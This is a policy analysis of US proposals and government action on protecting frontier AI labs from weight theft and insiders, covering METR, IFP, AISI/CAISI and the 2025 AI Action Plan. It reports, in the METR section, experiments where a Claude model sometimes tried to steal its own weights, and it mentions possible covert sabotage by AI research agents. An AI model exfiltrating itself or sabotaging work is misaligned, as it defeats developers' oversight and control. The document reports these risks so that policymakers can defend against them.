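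Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA to make their tools and expertise available to the labs. It called the labs' existing defenses "woefully inadequate". Its evidence was a 2024 letter from two OpenAI whistleblowers. That is weak support for a judgment about the whole industry, although RAND's work also suggests that no lab could withstand an attack by a leading state.

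The group's main practical idea was regular penetration tests, in which intelligence agencies would try to break into the labs and then help them fix the weaknesses. Labs could decline, but they would then lose access to defense contracts and other sensitive government work. A realistic attack reveals things that a paper audit misses, such as whether anyone notices the intruder. The list of weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign spy, so the agencies and the lab would have to guard it closely and fix them quickly.

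In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington national security think tank, asked the government to work with the private sector to raise "security requirements" for AI labs and data centers to protect against theft and interference. Their summary does not specify whether the requirements would be binding. In November 2024 comments, CNAS (2024) had recommended that companies, CISA, the NSA and others develop data center security standards proportionate to emerging risks.

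### When a lab should move to stronger security

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to match a model's protection to what the model can do. Most AI models do not need protection against the world's best intelligence services, and providing it would waste money and slow research. METR's first recommendation was that the government and companies improve the information security and internal controls of the leading American developers. Internal controls are safeguards against misuse by a company's own staff or AI systems.

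METR wanted common security practices organized into graduated levels, with RAND's scale as a possible starting point. It proposed that federal experts share intelligence about spies with labs and, if a lab asked, test its defenses with attacks at the level of a foreign state. More ambitiously, it suggested that the government and the big cloud companies could develop special hardware and data centers for the most sensitive work. METR noted that executives' own statements suggested the major developers could not yet withstand attacks by hostile states.

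METR also wanted the government to prepare for mandatory rules. Developers whose models exceeded a certain level of capability might have to be able to stop at least cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3. The government could require stronger security if tests or forecasts indicated a national security risk. METR wrote "prepare and consider", so it was proposing a contingency plan rather than immediate regulation.

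Two of its reasons go beyond the usual argument about lost investment. AI systems were getting better at AI research. METR had found that the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time human experts need for them, had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over half an hour. A thief who stole a sufficiently capable model could use it as a staff of automated researchers to build further models.

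The other reason was that a model might try to escape. METR cited experiments by Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights when given an opportunity. This artificial test was far from a real escape, but it shows why a lab might want to limit what its own models can reach. Several ordinary security measures would help, such as caps on how much data can leave a server.

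The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) focused on SL5. The institute, a think tank, leads the SL5 Task Force, which was developing technical plans, estimates of lost productivity and prototype components with input from frontier labs. The task force aimed to make American labs able to deploy SL5 within one to three months of deciding to. The institute asked for federal support for this preparation, but would leave the decision to deploy to the labs. It had an interest in that support because it leads the task force.

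The institute wrote that AI systems might automate AI research as early as late 2025, and quite likely would in 2026. From then on, small acts of covert sabotage could add up, because each damaged result would feed into later work. The combined damage might cause the United States to lose its lead. The institute thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare.

It makes sense to prepare for SL5 early, whoever decides when to deploy it, because redesigning a data center takes years and a lab that starts only after a model becomes dangerous will be too late. Leaving that decision to the labs is harder to defend. The Institute for Security and Technology expected them to deploy SL5 once the balance between security and productivity clearly favored it. But if the Institute for Progress was right about competition, a lab would judge that balance by its own losses and wait too long.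 METR's capability thresholds could avoid this problem because a dangerous test result, rather than a company's commercial judgment, would trigger the stronger protection, but they work only if the tests detect the danger in time.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed carefully limited exemptions from antitrust law as a remedy for the competitive pressure, so that labs could work together on security and share the results. The labs faced many of the same expensive problems, such as restricting access to secrets without slowing down research. With legal protection, they might also agree to adopt the same measures at the same time, so that none gained an advantage by holding back. Without tight limits on the exemption, competitors could use security meetings to discuss prices or agree on standards that newcomers could not afford.

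### Compulsory breach reports and exercises

Outsiders knew little about how often anyone broke into the labs, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the government to collect this information. Its March 11 submission, *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), called on the government to gather data on cyber incidents by recognizing frontier AI as essential infrastructure. *The Elite Eight* (2025), the center's follow-up list of March 26, proposed requiring frontier developers to tell the government whenever outside hackers breached their systems, possibly by expanding the existing reporting framework for critical infrastructure.

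Congress had created such a framework in 2022. It required companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once the agency finished a detailed rule. Months after the White House published its AI plan, a CISA official told reporters that an announcement about the rule was still perhaps weeks away, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A separate requirement for a handful of frontier labs might have taken effect sooner.

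Reports from several labs would let analysts spot a campaign that no single company could see, and warn the other targets. They would also provide better evidence on whether thefts are rare or just kept secret. Companies have good reasons not to report a breach, since the news can scare off customers and lead to lawsuits, so a voluntary system would probably miss many of the most important incidents.

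A duty to report would miss intrusions that a lab failed to detect, and harsh penalties could discourage a company from looking hard for them. *The Elite Eight* mentions only outside hackers, so its wording would also miss an employee who copied a model for a foreign buyer.

Van Beek wanted a program to protect whistleblowers who exposed negligence at AI companies, and he wanted NIST to tell companies which security incidents they must always report. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked for whistleblower protection, including for people who warned about dangerous conduct that was not clearly illegal. Such protection could bring out problems that management did not want to disclose. The group also proposed incident reports, but these would be voluntary and would cover harmful behavior by AI systems rather than break-ins.

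The Center for AI Policy also wanted to make emergency exercises compulsory for frontier developers. CISA had held an exercise with companies in 2024 to rehearse the response to AI security incidents, which OpenAI had praised, and the center proposed expanding the program. Its suggested scenarios were autonomous cyberattacks, biological threats and drone attacks on infrastructure. An exercise on stolen weights would be more relevant to lab security, since a company would have to decide within hours whether to shut down a cluster and whom in the government to call.

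*The Elite Eight* overstates support for breach reporting when it presents these ideas as broadly supported. It cites OpenAI's description of AI as "critical infrastructure" and Google's request for more sharing of threat information with industry. Neither statement endorses requiring labs to report breaches.

The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favors free markets, preferred to avoid such duties. It welcomed the repeal of Biden's AI order and distinguished security, which it considered essential to American leadership, from "safety", which it associated with overcaution. It asked CISA for voluntary guidelines and for advice tailored to industries such as energy and finance. It made no specific request to protect labs from theft. "Security" was a popular word in March 2025, but it could mean protecting either the users of AI or its developers.

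### Whether open weights conflict with lab security

Some companies release their model weights publicly instead of guarding them. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, wanted the government to encourage open release and to put no export controls on open models. It argued that open weights increase competition, lower prices and let small firms adapt models they could not afford to train. It also argued that controls would hurt American companies without preventing hostile countries from developing their own AI.

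The economic argument for open weights is plausible, though the AI Alliance's figures do not measure how much of the gain depends on them. Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could raise annual US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points over a decade of widespread adoption, but that estimate covers AI in general.

Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing AI models. *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), a summary of the company's submission, says that open systems help AI meet the highest standards of security. Outsiders can inspect an open model for flaws, and an organization can run it on its own computers without sending data to the developer. The R Street Institute gave the example of Microsoft, which put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on isolated servers so that researchers could experiment with it without exposing sensitive data. Such measures protect the people who use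 a model but don't affect who can copy its weights.

Other groups wanted to stop the most dangerous models from spreading at all. Van Beek proposed export controls on a small category of top models, with no exception for open ones. An expert body such as NIST would set the limits, considering intelligence agencies' assessments and whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists make biological weapons. This would have been a major change, because the Diffusion Rule had not restricted open weights. In an earlier comment to the Commerce Department, *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights*, the Center for AI Policy had also wanted to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, called for limits on dangerous proliferation in its *Response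 to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*. The response's summary does not mention measures to secure the labs.

The Institute for Progress wanted both strong lab security and a thriving open-source sector. It said models with "highly offense-favored capabilities", meaning abilities that help attackers more than defenders, would need protection from adversaries, and it named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the main areas of concern. It wanted the government to support the open release of models without such abilities.

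The Institute for Progress wanted American open models to succeed for strategic reasons. Users had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from Hugging Face in the previous month, and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. Governments and infrastructure operators like open models because they can control them, and may stay with the first one they approve. The institute feared that Chinese models could spread propaganda or contain backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave in response to a signal. It proposed prizes for reliable American open models that came with proof that they had no backdoors and little potential for misuse.

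For most models, this division removes the conflict. METR explained that a developer that keeps its weights secure can choose to publish them, share them with trusted partners, use them only internally, or wait, but loses that choice once someone steals them. Lab security therefore protects a company's freedom to publish a model as well as its freedom to keep it private.

Developers of open models also need security before release. If final tests reveal a dangerous ability, they can hold the model back only if nobody has already stolen it. Sabotage is an even stronger reason for security, because an intruder who hid a backdoor in the model before publication could reach everyone who downloaded it. The Institute for Progress noted that there was no reliable way to detect such a backdoor.

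The conflict remains for the most capable models, where the institute's distinction is hard to apply. The ability to find software flaws helps both criminals who exploit them and companies that fix them. Users may also discover new abilities after a model is published, when nobody can recall the copies. The Institute for Progress did not say who would classify the models or what would happen to a lab that wanted to publish one classified as unsuitable for publication. Van Beek's proposal answers these questions more clearly, but it would let officials veto publication, which the AI Alliance firmly opposed.

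The AI Alliance's claim that export controls would not stop hostile countries is convincing for models that Chinese developers can already match. It is weaker for a model well ahead of anything they have, because open release would give them the weights. That model would also be the most attractive one to steal. Strict security for a closed model, however, achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download.

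## From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Some of the March 2025 proposals relied on the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office at NIST that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, suggested that a remodeled AISI could run its proposed partnership with the government. But when the proposals were due, it was unclear whether AISI would survive.

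### AISI and the threat to it

The Commerce Department set up AISI in late 2023, following Biden's Executive Order 14110. By January 2025 it had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). The staff included computer scientists and cybersecurity experts from places such as Stanford and MIT.

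AISI had agreements with two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the terms described in NIST's announcement of August 29, 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure models' abilities and risks and to reduce the risks, and would suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The announcement does not mention any review of how the companies secured their models.

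Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the policy behind AISI but did not abolish the institute. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. NIST also had no permanent director.

On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Lawfare put the planned number at 497. The cuts targeted staff still on probation, which typically lasts a year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the cuts could be fatal for AISI because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

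There were also hopeful signs. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted "light-touch" AI standards like those in cybersecurity. In February, Britain kept its own institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and disinformation.

### What respondents wanted for AISI

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve AISI and build on its agreements with developers. It also wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the labs and the security agencies, and to have access to classified computing to run them. Its main evidence was that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.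 It also reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a national security danger, but argued that the government should be able to test later models quickly.

The Institute for Progress thought AISI was the natural place for this work. AISI had a strong technical team, and NIST could hire flexibly, paid well by government standards, and had the industry's trust. But NIST's mission is not focused on national security, and the think tank expected that without clear demand from the White House, AISI would drift toward writing guidelines like NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks. It wanted the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council to give AISI a national security mission and have it report directly to security decision-makers. AISI's staff would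 judge what American and foreign models could do, predict the consequences for national security, and advise on matters such as the technical limits in export controls.

For this work, AISI would use unreleased model weights and research findings from the labs. The government would then hold some of the secrets that lab security is meant to protect, and a spy who could not get into a lab might try AISI instead. The Institute for Progress did not explain how AISI would guard this material.

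The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cared less about AISI itself. It wanted an AI Center of Excellence within NIST to run tests, develop standards and advise other agencies, and would accept "restructuring, re-housing, or replacing" AISI to get one. It thought the government critically needed a "center of gravity" for these functions. The center would lead classified and unclassified testing, but the NSA could develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons could develop those on nuclear and radiological dangers. This would strain a small office less, because it would not need its own experts on every kind of weapon.

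Americans for Responsible Innovation made empowering AISI its first recommendation. It wanted the institute to keep the White House informed about how advances in AI were changing the dangers, and to test foreign models to measure the American lead. The institute would report its findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP where appropriate.

Google and CNAS supported this kind of work, but neither Google's proposal nor CNAS's summary named AISI. Chilukuri and colleagues at CNAS wanted the government to better understand and engage with new AI opportunities and risks. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary tests for major AI risks and help develop a private testing industry. It also proposed that countries accept the results of tests done in a developer's home country, which it called "test once, run everywhere". This would save money for American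 companies that sell worldwide, but only if foreign governments trusted the American tests.

TechTarget reported that another think tank wanted to keep AISI but refocus it on "foundational standards for AI governance", which was close to the role that the Institute for Progress wanted AISI to avoid. The choice mattered for a staff of about 30 because testing an unreleased model takes engineers who can work quickly before launch, while setting a standard usually takes long negotiations with companies and other countries.

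None of these groups wanted AISI to take charge of protecting the labs. Anthropic had asked NIST as a whole for security standards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had turned to the NSA, the FBI and CISA. This division made sense because AISI's agreements concerned model behavior and the security agencies had far more experience with foreign spies.

### The new name and mandate

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). OpenAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had both asked for such a contact.

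Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure "to our national security standards". Carvão (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. The language also exaggerated how much would change for developers, because their agreements with AISI had been voluntary.

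Most of CAISI's new mandate concerned testing and assessment. The department told it to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for abilities that could threaten national security
- compare American and adversary AI systems, and follow the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems
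- develop testing methods and carry out tests with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad, where it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

CAISI would focus its tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This wording gave it less scope to test for dangers that had so far appeared only in artificial experiments, such as a model's attempts to steal its own weights, which METR had cited.

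The rest of the mandate came closest to addressing lab security. CAISI would work with other parts of NIST on guidelines and best practices to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", and would help industry develop voluntary standards. The security of AI systems could include protecting weights from theft, but the department did not mention weights, theft, espionage or insiders. The department offered companies technical help but did not promise threat intelligence, security clearances or money.

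CAISI later seems to have taken the phrase to mean mainly protecting models from being tricked or tampered with. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* gave examples of CAISI's security work, including work on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions. CAISI was also simulating attacks on AI agents and studying how to detect backdoors. None of the examples concerned stolen weights or disloyal employees.

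In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description with regard to testing. The Institute for Progress also got much of the national security focus it had wanted, but not the direct line to decision-makers. The Commerce Department listed agencies for CAISI to coordinate with, but did not tell it to report to the National Security Council.

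### CAISI's seventeen tasks in the plan

Seven weeks later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a prominent place. According to NIST (2026), the plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST, and gives CAISI seventeen tasks. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also contains seventeen, but only if an action that the White House printed twice is counted twice.

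| CAISI's role | Task |
|---|---|
| Leads | Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points |
| Leads | Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share good testing practices |
| Leads | Test frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers |
| Leads | Assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and compare them with American ones |
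| Shares the lead, as part of NIST | Publish guidelines for federal agencies that test AI for their own use |
| Shares the lead, as part of NIST | Work with industry to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams |
| Shares the lead, as part of NIST, with defense and intelligence bodies | Create technical standards for high-security AI data centers |
| Shares the lead with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and intelligence agencies | Work with leading American developers to protect AI innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats |
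| Joint work, no leader named | Build and update national security tests (printed twice) |
| Joint work, no leader named | Organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems, including for security flaws |
| Joint work, no leader named | Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| Joins; DARPA leads | Develop technology for understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to trick |
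| Joins; Homeland Security leads | Set up an information sharing and analysis center for AI security threats |
| Joins; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads | Write an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, the work of checking that a system is reliable and secure |
| Adviser | Be available to agencies' security chiefs, who would have to consult CAISI as appropriate under revised federal incident response playbooks |
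| Employer | Recruit leading AI researchers, as other agencies would too |

All four tasks that CAISI leads alone, and several of its joint tasks, concern testing or assessment. By June 2026, NIST listed an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model, among the center's work.

Only one of the seventeen tasks directly concerns protecting the companies that develop frontier models, and CAISI shares the lead on it. The data center standards and the information sharing center could also help labs, but the White House intended the standards for military and intelligence use and the center for critical infrastructure generally. Intelligence on foreign AI projects might reveal a theft after it happened.

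Testing a model and protecting its developer require different work. Testers can check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by giving it difficult tasks and having biologists judge the answers. They would have to examine the developer's networks, buildings and staff to find out whether a spy could steal the model. A lab could pass a thorough test of its model's abilities and still leave the weights where a dishonest employee could copy them.

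The White House wrote that the risks in American frontier models were likely to be a preview of what adversaries would soon have, which is a good reason to test those models early. But theft can give adversaries the same capabilities sooner, and testing does not prevent theft. Test results can still help with security by showing which models need the strongest protection, as METR had proposed. That requires someone to act on a worrying result, and the plan does not link any test result to a required level of protection.

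CAISI's evaluations of foreign models have even less to do with lab security. If CAISI finds a backdoor in a Chinese model, it can warn the American businesses and infrastructure operators that use the model. The warning protects those users but does not make an American developer's weights harder to steal.

### Staff, money and legal powers in mid-2025

If CAISI had kept all of AISI's roughly 30 employees, it would have had fewer than two for each task in the plan. The White House seems to have recognized this problem, since it told agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI was still looking for staff in December 2025. NIST wanted software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity and biology, all of whom would be useful mainly for testing. It did not ask for specialists in counterintelligence or personnel screening, whom CAISI would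 need to advise a lab on insider threats.

The plan included no budget for CAISI, and only Congress could have provided new money. The Federation of American Scientists later proposed, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, that Congress and the administration turn CAISI into a better-funded "CAISI+" with a clear mandate on large-scale AI risks. CNAS (2025) wrote in November that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a few companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

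CAISI's legal powers were weaker still. The Commerce Department's mandate provided for voluntary agreements and standards, but gave CAISI no power to make developers hand over models for testing or show how they protected the weights. Biden's executive order had required developers to report on this protection, but that duty ended with the order. In a commentary on the plan, the Institute for Law & AI argued that giving the government the personnel, expertise and authority to guard against the dangers of advanced AI should be a bipartisan priority.

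A voluntary arrangement probably works better for testing than for security. A government test can give a developer useful things, such as the opinion of weapons experts it could not easily hire. The developer may also want to show customers that it cooperates. But a lab with poor defenses has more to lose by letting officials examine them.

CAISI's lack of legal powers also has an advantage, because companies may be more open with an agency that cannot punish them. The Institute for Progress had listed the industry's trust as one of NIST's strengths. CAISI could therefore be a good place for labs to discuss common security problems and work out standards. But if a lab suspected that a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of its engineers, it would need help from the FBI or an intelligence agency.

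## What the July 2025 plan says about protecting AI developers

Three of Trump's advisers signed the AI Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, did most of the writing. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, Ball joined OSTP in mid-April 2025 and announced on August 11 that he had stepped down.

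Ball described the drafting in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview about his time in government. Agencies sent him comments, and when these conflicted, he decided what the text would say. By late April his draft was about 75% similar to the final version, and he spent the next two and a half months settling the details with the agencies. To avoid leaks and delays, he sent each agency only the parts that concerned it and showed them the whole plan at the last minute. This may be one reason the measures that bear on lab security are scattered under about ten headings without cross-references.

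### Recommendations without deadlines or new money

The plan has 30 headings and 103 bulleted actions. Each heading is followed by a paragraph on the government's aims and a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". On his last day at the White House, Ball said in the podcast *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that the headings amounted to a national AI strategy and that the actions were steps agencies could take right away. He expected agencies to add their own measures to serve the same aims.

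The plan is not legally binding and does not require any agency or company to do anything specific (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025). On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders that do bind agencies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that these orders put some of the plan's recommendations into effect. They cover ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, permits for data centers, and AI exports, but not the protection of AI developers from theft.

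Ball called the plan "more of a report" and noted that it contains no "shalls". He chose actions that agencies could take under their existing legal powers and budgets. Frazier and colleagues discussed how he adjusted some of them to fit an agency's staff and funds. An agency that wanted to do more for the labs would therefore have to take staff and money from other work.

Many actions start with a lead agency's name, but some have no agency listed, and no action has a completion date. According to MeriTalk, the White House said only that it would take the actions "in the coming weeks and months". Ball told Statecraft that the parts of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines.

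OSTP got the job of overseeing the work, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing. OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 employees when Ball left. It cannot control other agencies' budgets or order them to act, so if persuasion fails, its main recourse is to ask the president's chief of staff to intervene.

### Theft and model weights in the text

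The AI Action Plan mentions theft once, in its introduction, where it states that the country must "prevent our advanced technologies from being misused or stolen by malicious actors" and that this will require "constant vigilance". This is one of three principles for the whole plan, along with helping American workers and keeping AI free from ideological bias. But "advanced technologies" covers chips and manufacturing equipment as well as models. AGORA's copy of the plan leaves out the introduction, and the policy sections it includes never use the words "theft" or "espionage".

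The policy sections mention model weights only under "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The White House wrote there that academic researchers often need access to a model's weights and training data. It wanted to create a supportive environment for open models but let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. The plan gives no advice on guarding weights and sets no level of protection for them.

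The plan is more detailed about keeping chips from adversaries. It proposes exploring the use of location features on advanced chips to check that they are not in countries of concern. It also proposes new export controls on components of chipmaking machines and monitoring of where smugglers might be diverting chips. It does not propose export controls on model weights.

### The single action on protecting developers

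The provision closest to lab security is the only action under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", which comes between a section on military use of AI and one on deepfakes in court. Four other headings in the plan also have only one action.

That action is a single sentence. The Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members of the IC" are to lead an effort to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" and so "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks". The White House listed the risks as "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

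Each named leader has something to offer. The Defense Department includes the NSA, Homeland Security includes CISA, and CAISI already worked with developers on testing. But with so many leaders, none is clearly responsible if nothing happens. The White House chose a single leader for other projects, such as Homeland Security for the new information-sharing center.

The list of lead agencies omits the FBI, which would normally investigate foreign spying at a lab. The FBI could still take part, because its intelligence branch belongs to the intelligence community. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that every agency wanted to be named in every action and that he had to settle these disputes. That might explain why the list is so long, though he did not discuss this action.

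The recommendation that agencies "collaborate" with developers is weakly worded. Agencies could meet it by giving labs classified briefings and testing their defenses, or by holding a few meetings, and developers could decline to take part. Elsewhere the White House told agencies to "create" standards, "establish" a center or "publish" a document, and anyone can check whether they have done so. Collaboration has no finished product, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether, or how well, the agencies had carried it out.

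The White House recommended binding requirements on other subjects but attached no comparable condition to a developer's security. In the biosecurity section, it wanted to require institutions that receive federal research money to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it wanted a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". In the free speech section, it wanted the government to contract only with developers of frontier language models who kept their systems objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

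The action also leaves protection to the companies and limits the government's role to enabling the private sector. In the paragraph above it, the White House gave the government a larger role, calling it essential for the government to address risks to "American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". The division is sensible for daily work, because the companies run the networks and employ the staff. Enabling them could include sharing secret intelligence they lack, but the White House did not promise to do so, or to provide security clearances, equipment or money.

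The action is broad but vague. "AI innovations" could cover weights, training methods and unreleased products. "Insider threats" is the plan's only reference to disloyal employees, and "others" could include burglary, sabotage or a compromised supplier. The White House did not name China or any other state as the threat. It also did not specify the risks to "talent", which could include rivals hiring researchers away or foreign agents threatening them.

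It is also unclear which companies the action covers. Labs often keep their weights in cloud companies' data centers, and a company that only runs data centers may not count as a "leading American AI developer". Janet Egan wrote in an annotation of the plan for CNAS that the help should extend to data center owners and operators. The heading also refers to protecting the government's own AI innovations, but the action does not mention them.

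### Measures that reach private infrastructure

Several other provisions bear on lab security, but most of them protect someone other than the labs.

| Measure | Named leader | Whose systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping adversary technology out of AI infrastructure | None | Data centers in the United States, including developers' own |
| Security requirements for AI exports | Commerce Department | American AI systems sold abroad |
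| Information sharing center for AI security threats (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security | Critical infrastructure; the plan does not mention labs |
| Guidance on AI-specific threats | Homeland Security | Private companies in general |
| AI in incident response | NIST, including CAISI, for response teams | Public and private bodies |
| Standards for high-security data centers | Defense Department, IC, National Security Council, and NIST, including CAISI | Military and intelligence users |
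| Secure-by-design AI | Defense Department; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The government's own |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI | None; five bodies collaborate | Neither labs' nor the government's |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | None directly |

The measure on adversary technology clearly covers developers' own sites. It is one of seven actions on faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, and the only one that deals with security, although the heading ends "while Guaranteeing Security". The White House wanted the domestic "AI computing stack", meaning the chips, servers and software that AI runs on, to be built on American products. It also wanted the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI development to be free of information technology supplied by foreign adversaries, a legal category that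 includes China and Russia.

This would reduce the risk that a supplier hides a backdoor in a router or power controller and later uses it to spy on a cluster or shut it down. It would not stop an intruder with a stolen password or an employee who copies a file. The White House did not define "American products". Many of the best AI chips are American designs that a Taiwanese company manufactures, so a strict definition would exclude hardware that every lab needs.

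The White House did not say who would lead this measure, but it may be the easiest one to make binding. In the CNAS notes on the plan, Geoff Gertz explained that a 2019 executive order already lets the Commerce Department block or restrict the import and use of such technology. The department could therefore write a rule for data centers without waiting for Congress.

The export provision could protect copies of model weights in other countries. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of American hardware, models and software for foreign buyers. Federal agencies would then help with deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". According to Latham & Watkins, the executive order on exports required each proposal to include measures to secure the AI systems. The plan doesn't specify how strict the security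 requirements should be, and they would not apply to a lab's research cluster in the United States.

Under the plan, the State and Commerce Departments were also to develop "complementary technology protection measures, including in basic research and higher education", and share them with allied countries to counter risks from strategic adversaries. These measures could help protect training methods that academics and companies develop together, but they do not cover a lab's internal security.

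### Threat warnings and incident response

The planned AI-ISAC would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director would help Homeland Security with it. This part of the plan is mainly about companies that use AI. The White House wrote that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money for security and that their AI systems could become targets. Cybersecurity Dive also described this part of the plan as helping infrastructure operators protect their AI systems from hackers.

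The AI-ISAC would warn a power company if criminals found a way to mislead the model it uses to forecast demand. A frontier lab could use the same warning, but it would also want to know if a foreign intelligence service was sending fake job applicants to AI companies. The plan does not make clear whether the AI-ISAC would handle such ordinary espionage. It also does not make AI development a critical infrastructure sector, so a lab would probably have to join as an information technology company.

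Two related actions cover the private sector more generally. Homeland Security was to issue guidance on how to fix and respond to "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", and federal agencies were to tell companies about AI vulnerabilities they knew of, as appropriate. The agencies were to use existing channels, which would save time but might not suit classified information. A lab would benefit if an agency warned it of a flaw in software that many developers use to run their models. But both actions concern weaknesses in AI systems, and a thief can often reach a model's weights through an ordinary security weakness, such as an unpatched laptop.

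Under the plan's section on incident response, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams would have standards, procedures and equipment for incidents involving AI, including "fly-away kits", the portable tools that specialists take to the site of an attack. A lab that had just discovered an intruder could benefit if the specialists it called already understood training clusters. The section focuses more on failures of AI systems that could disrupt critical services, and it does not mention stolen models.

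The section's other two actions would help labs less. One would revise CISA's instructions for handling incidents at federal agencies, and the other would encourage the "responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" under a June 2025 executive order on cybersecurity. Neither would require a developer to report a breach to the government.

### Standards for the government's own systems

The plan's most demanding security goal applies to data centers for military and intelligence use. Because the White House expected agencies to use AI with some of their most sensitive data, these data centers would have to resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND's SL5 is designed to withstand. Four sets of government bodies were to write new technical standards with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers. The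 plan also encourages agencies to adopt classified computing environments for AI.

Ball told Statecraft that the standards were for data centers under contract to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. He said the plan was not proposing security regulation for private data centers, so the standards would not apply to a lab's own buildings. The House Science Committee likewise described their purpose as protecting sensitive government AI work.

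The White House wrote about the places where agencies use models, so the new standards might not cover the clusters where companies train them. If a lab supplied a model to an intelligence agency, the standards would protect the copy in the agency's data center but might not protect the one on the lab's own servers. Developers could still adopt the standards voluntarily, which would be easier if the government published an unclassified version.

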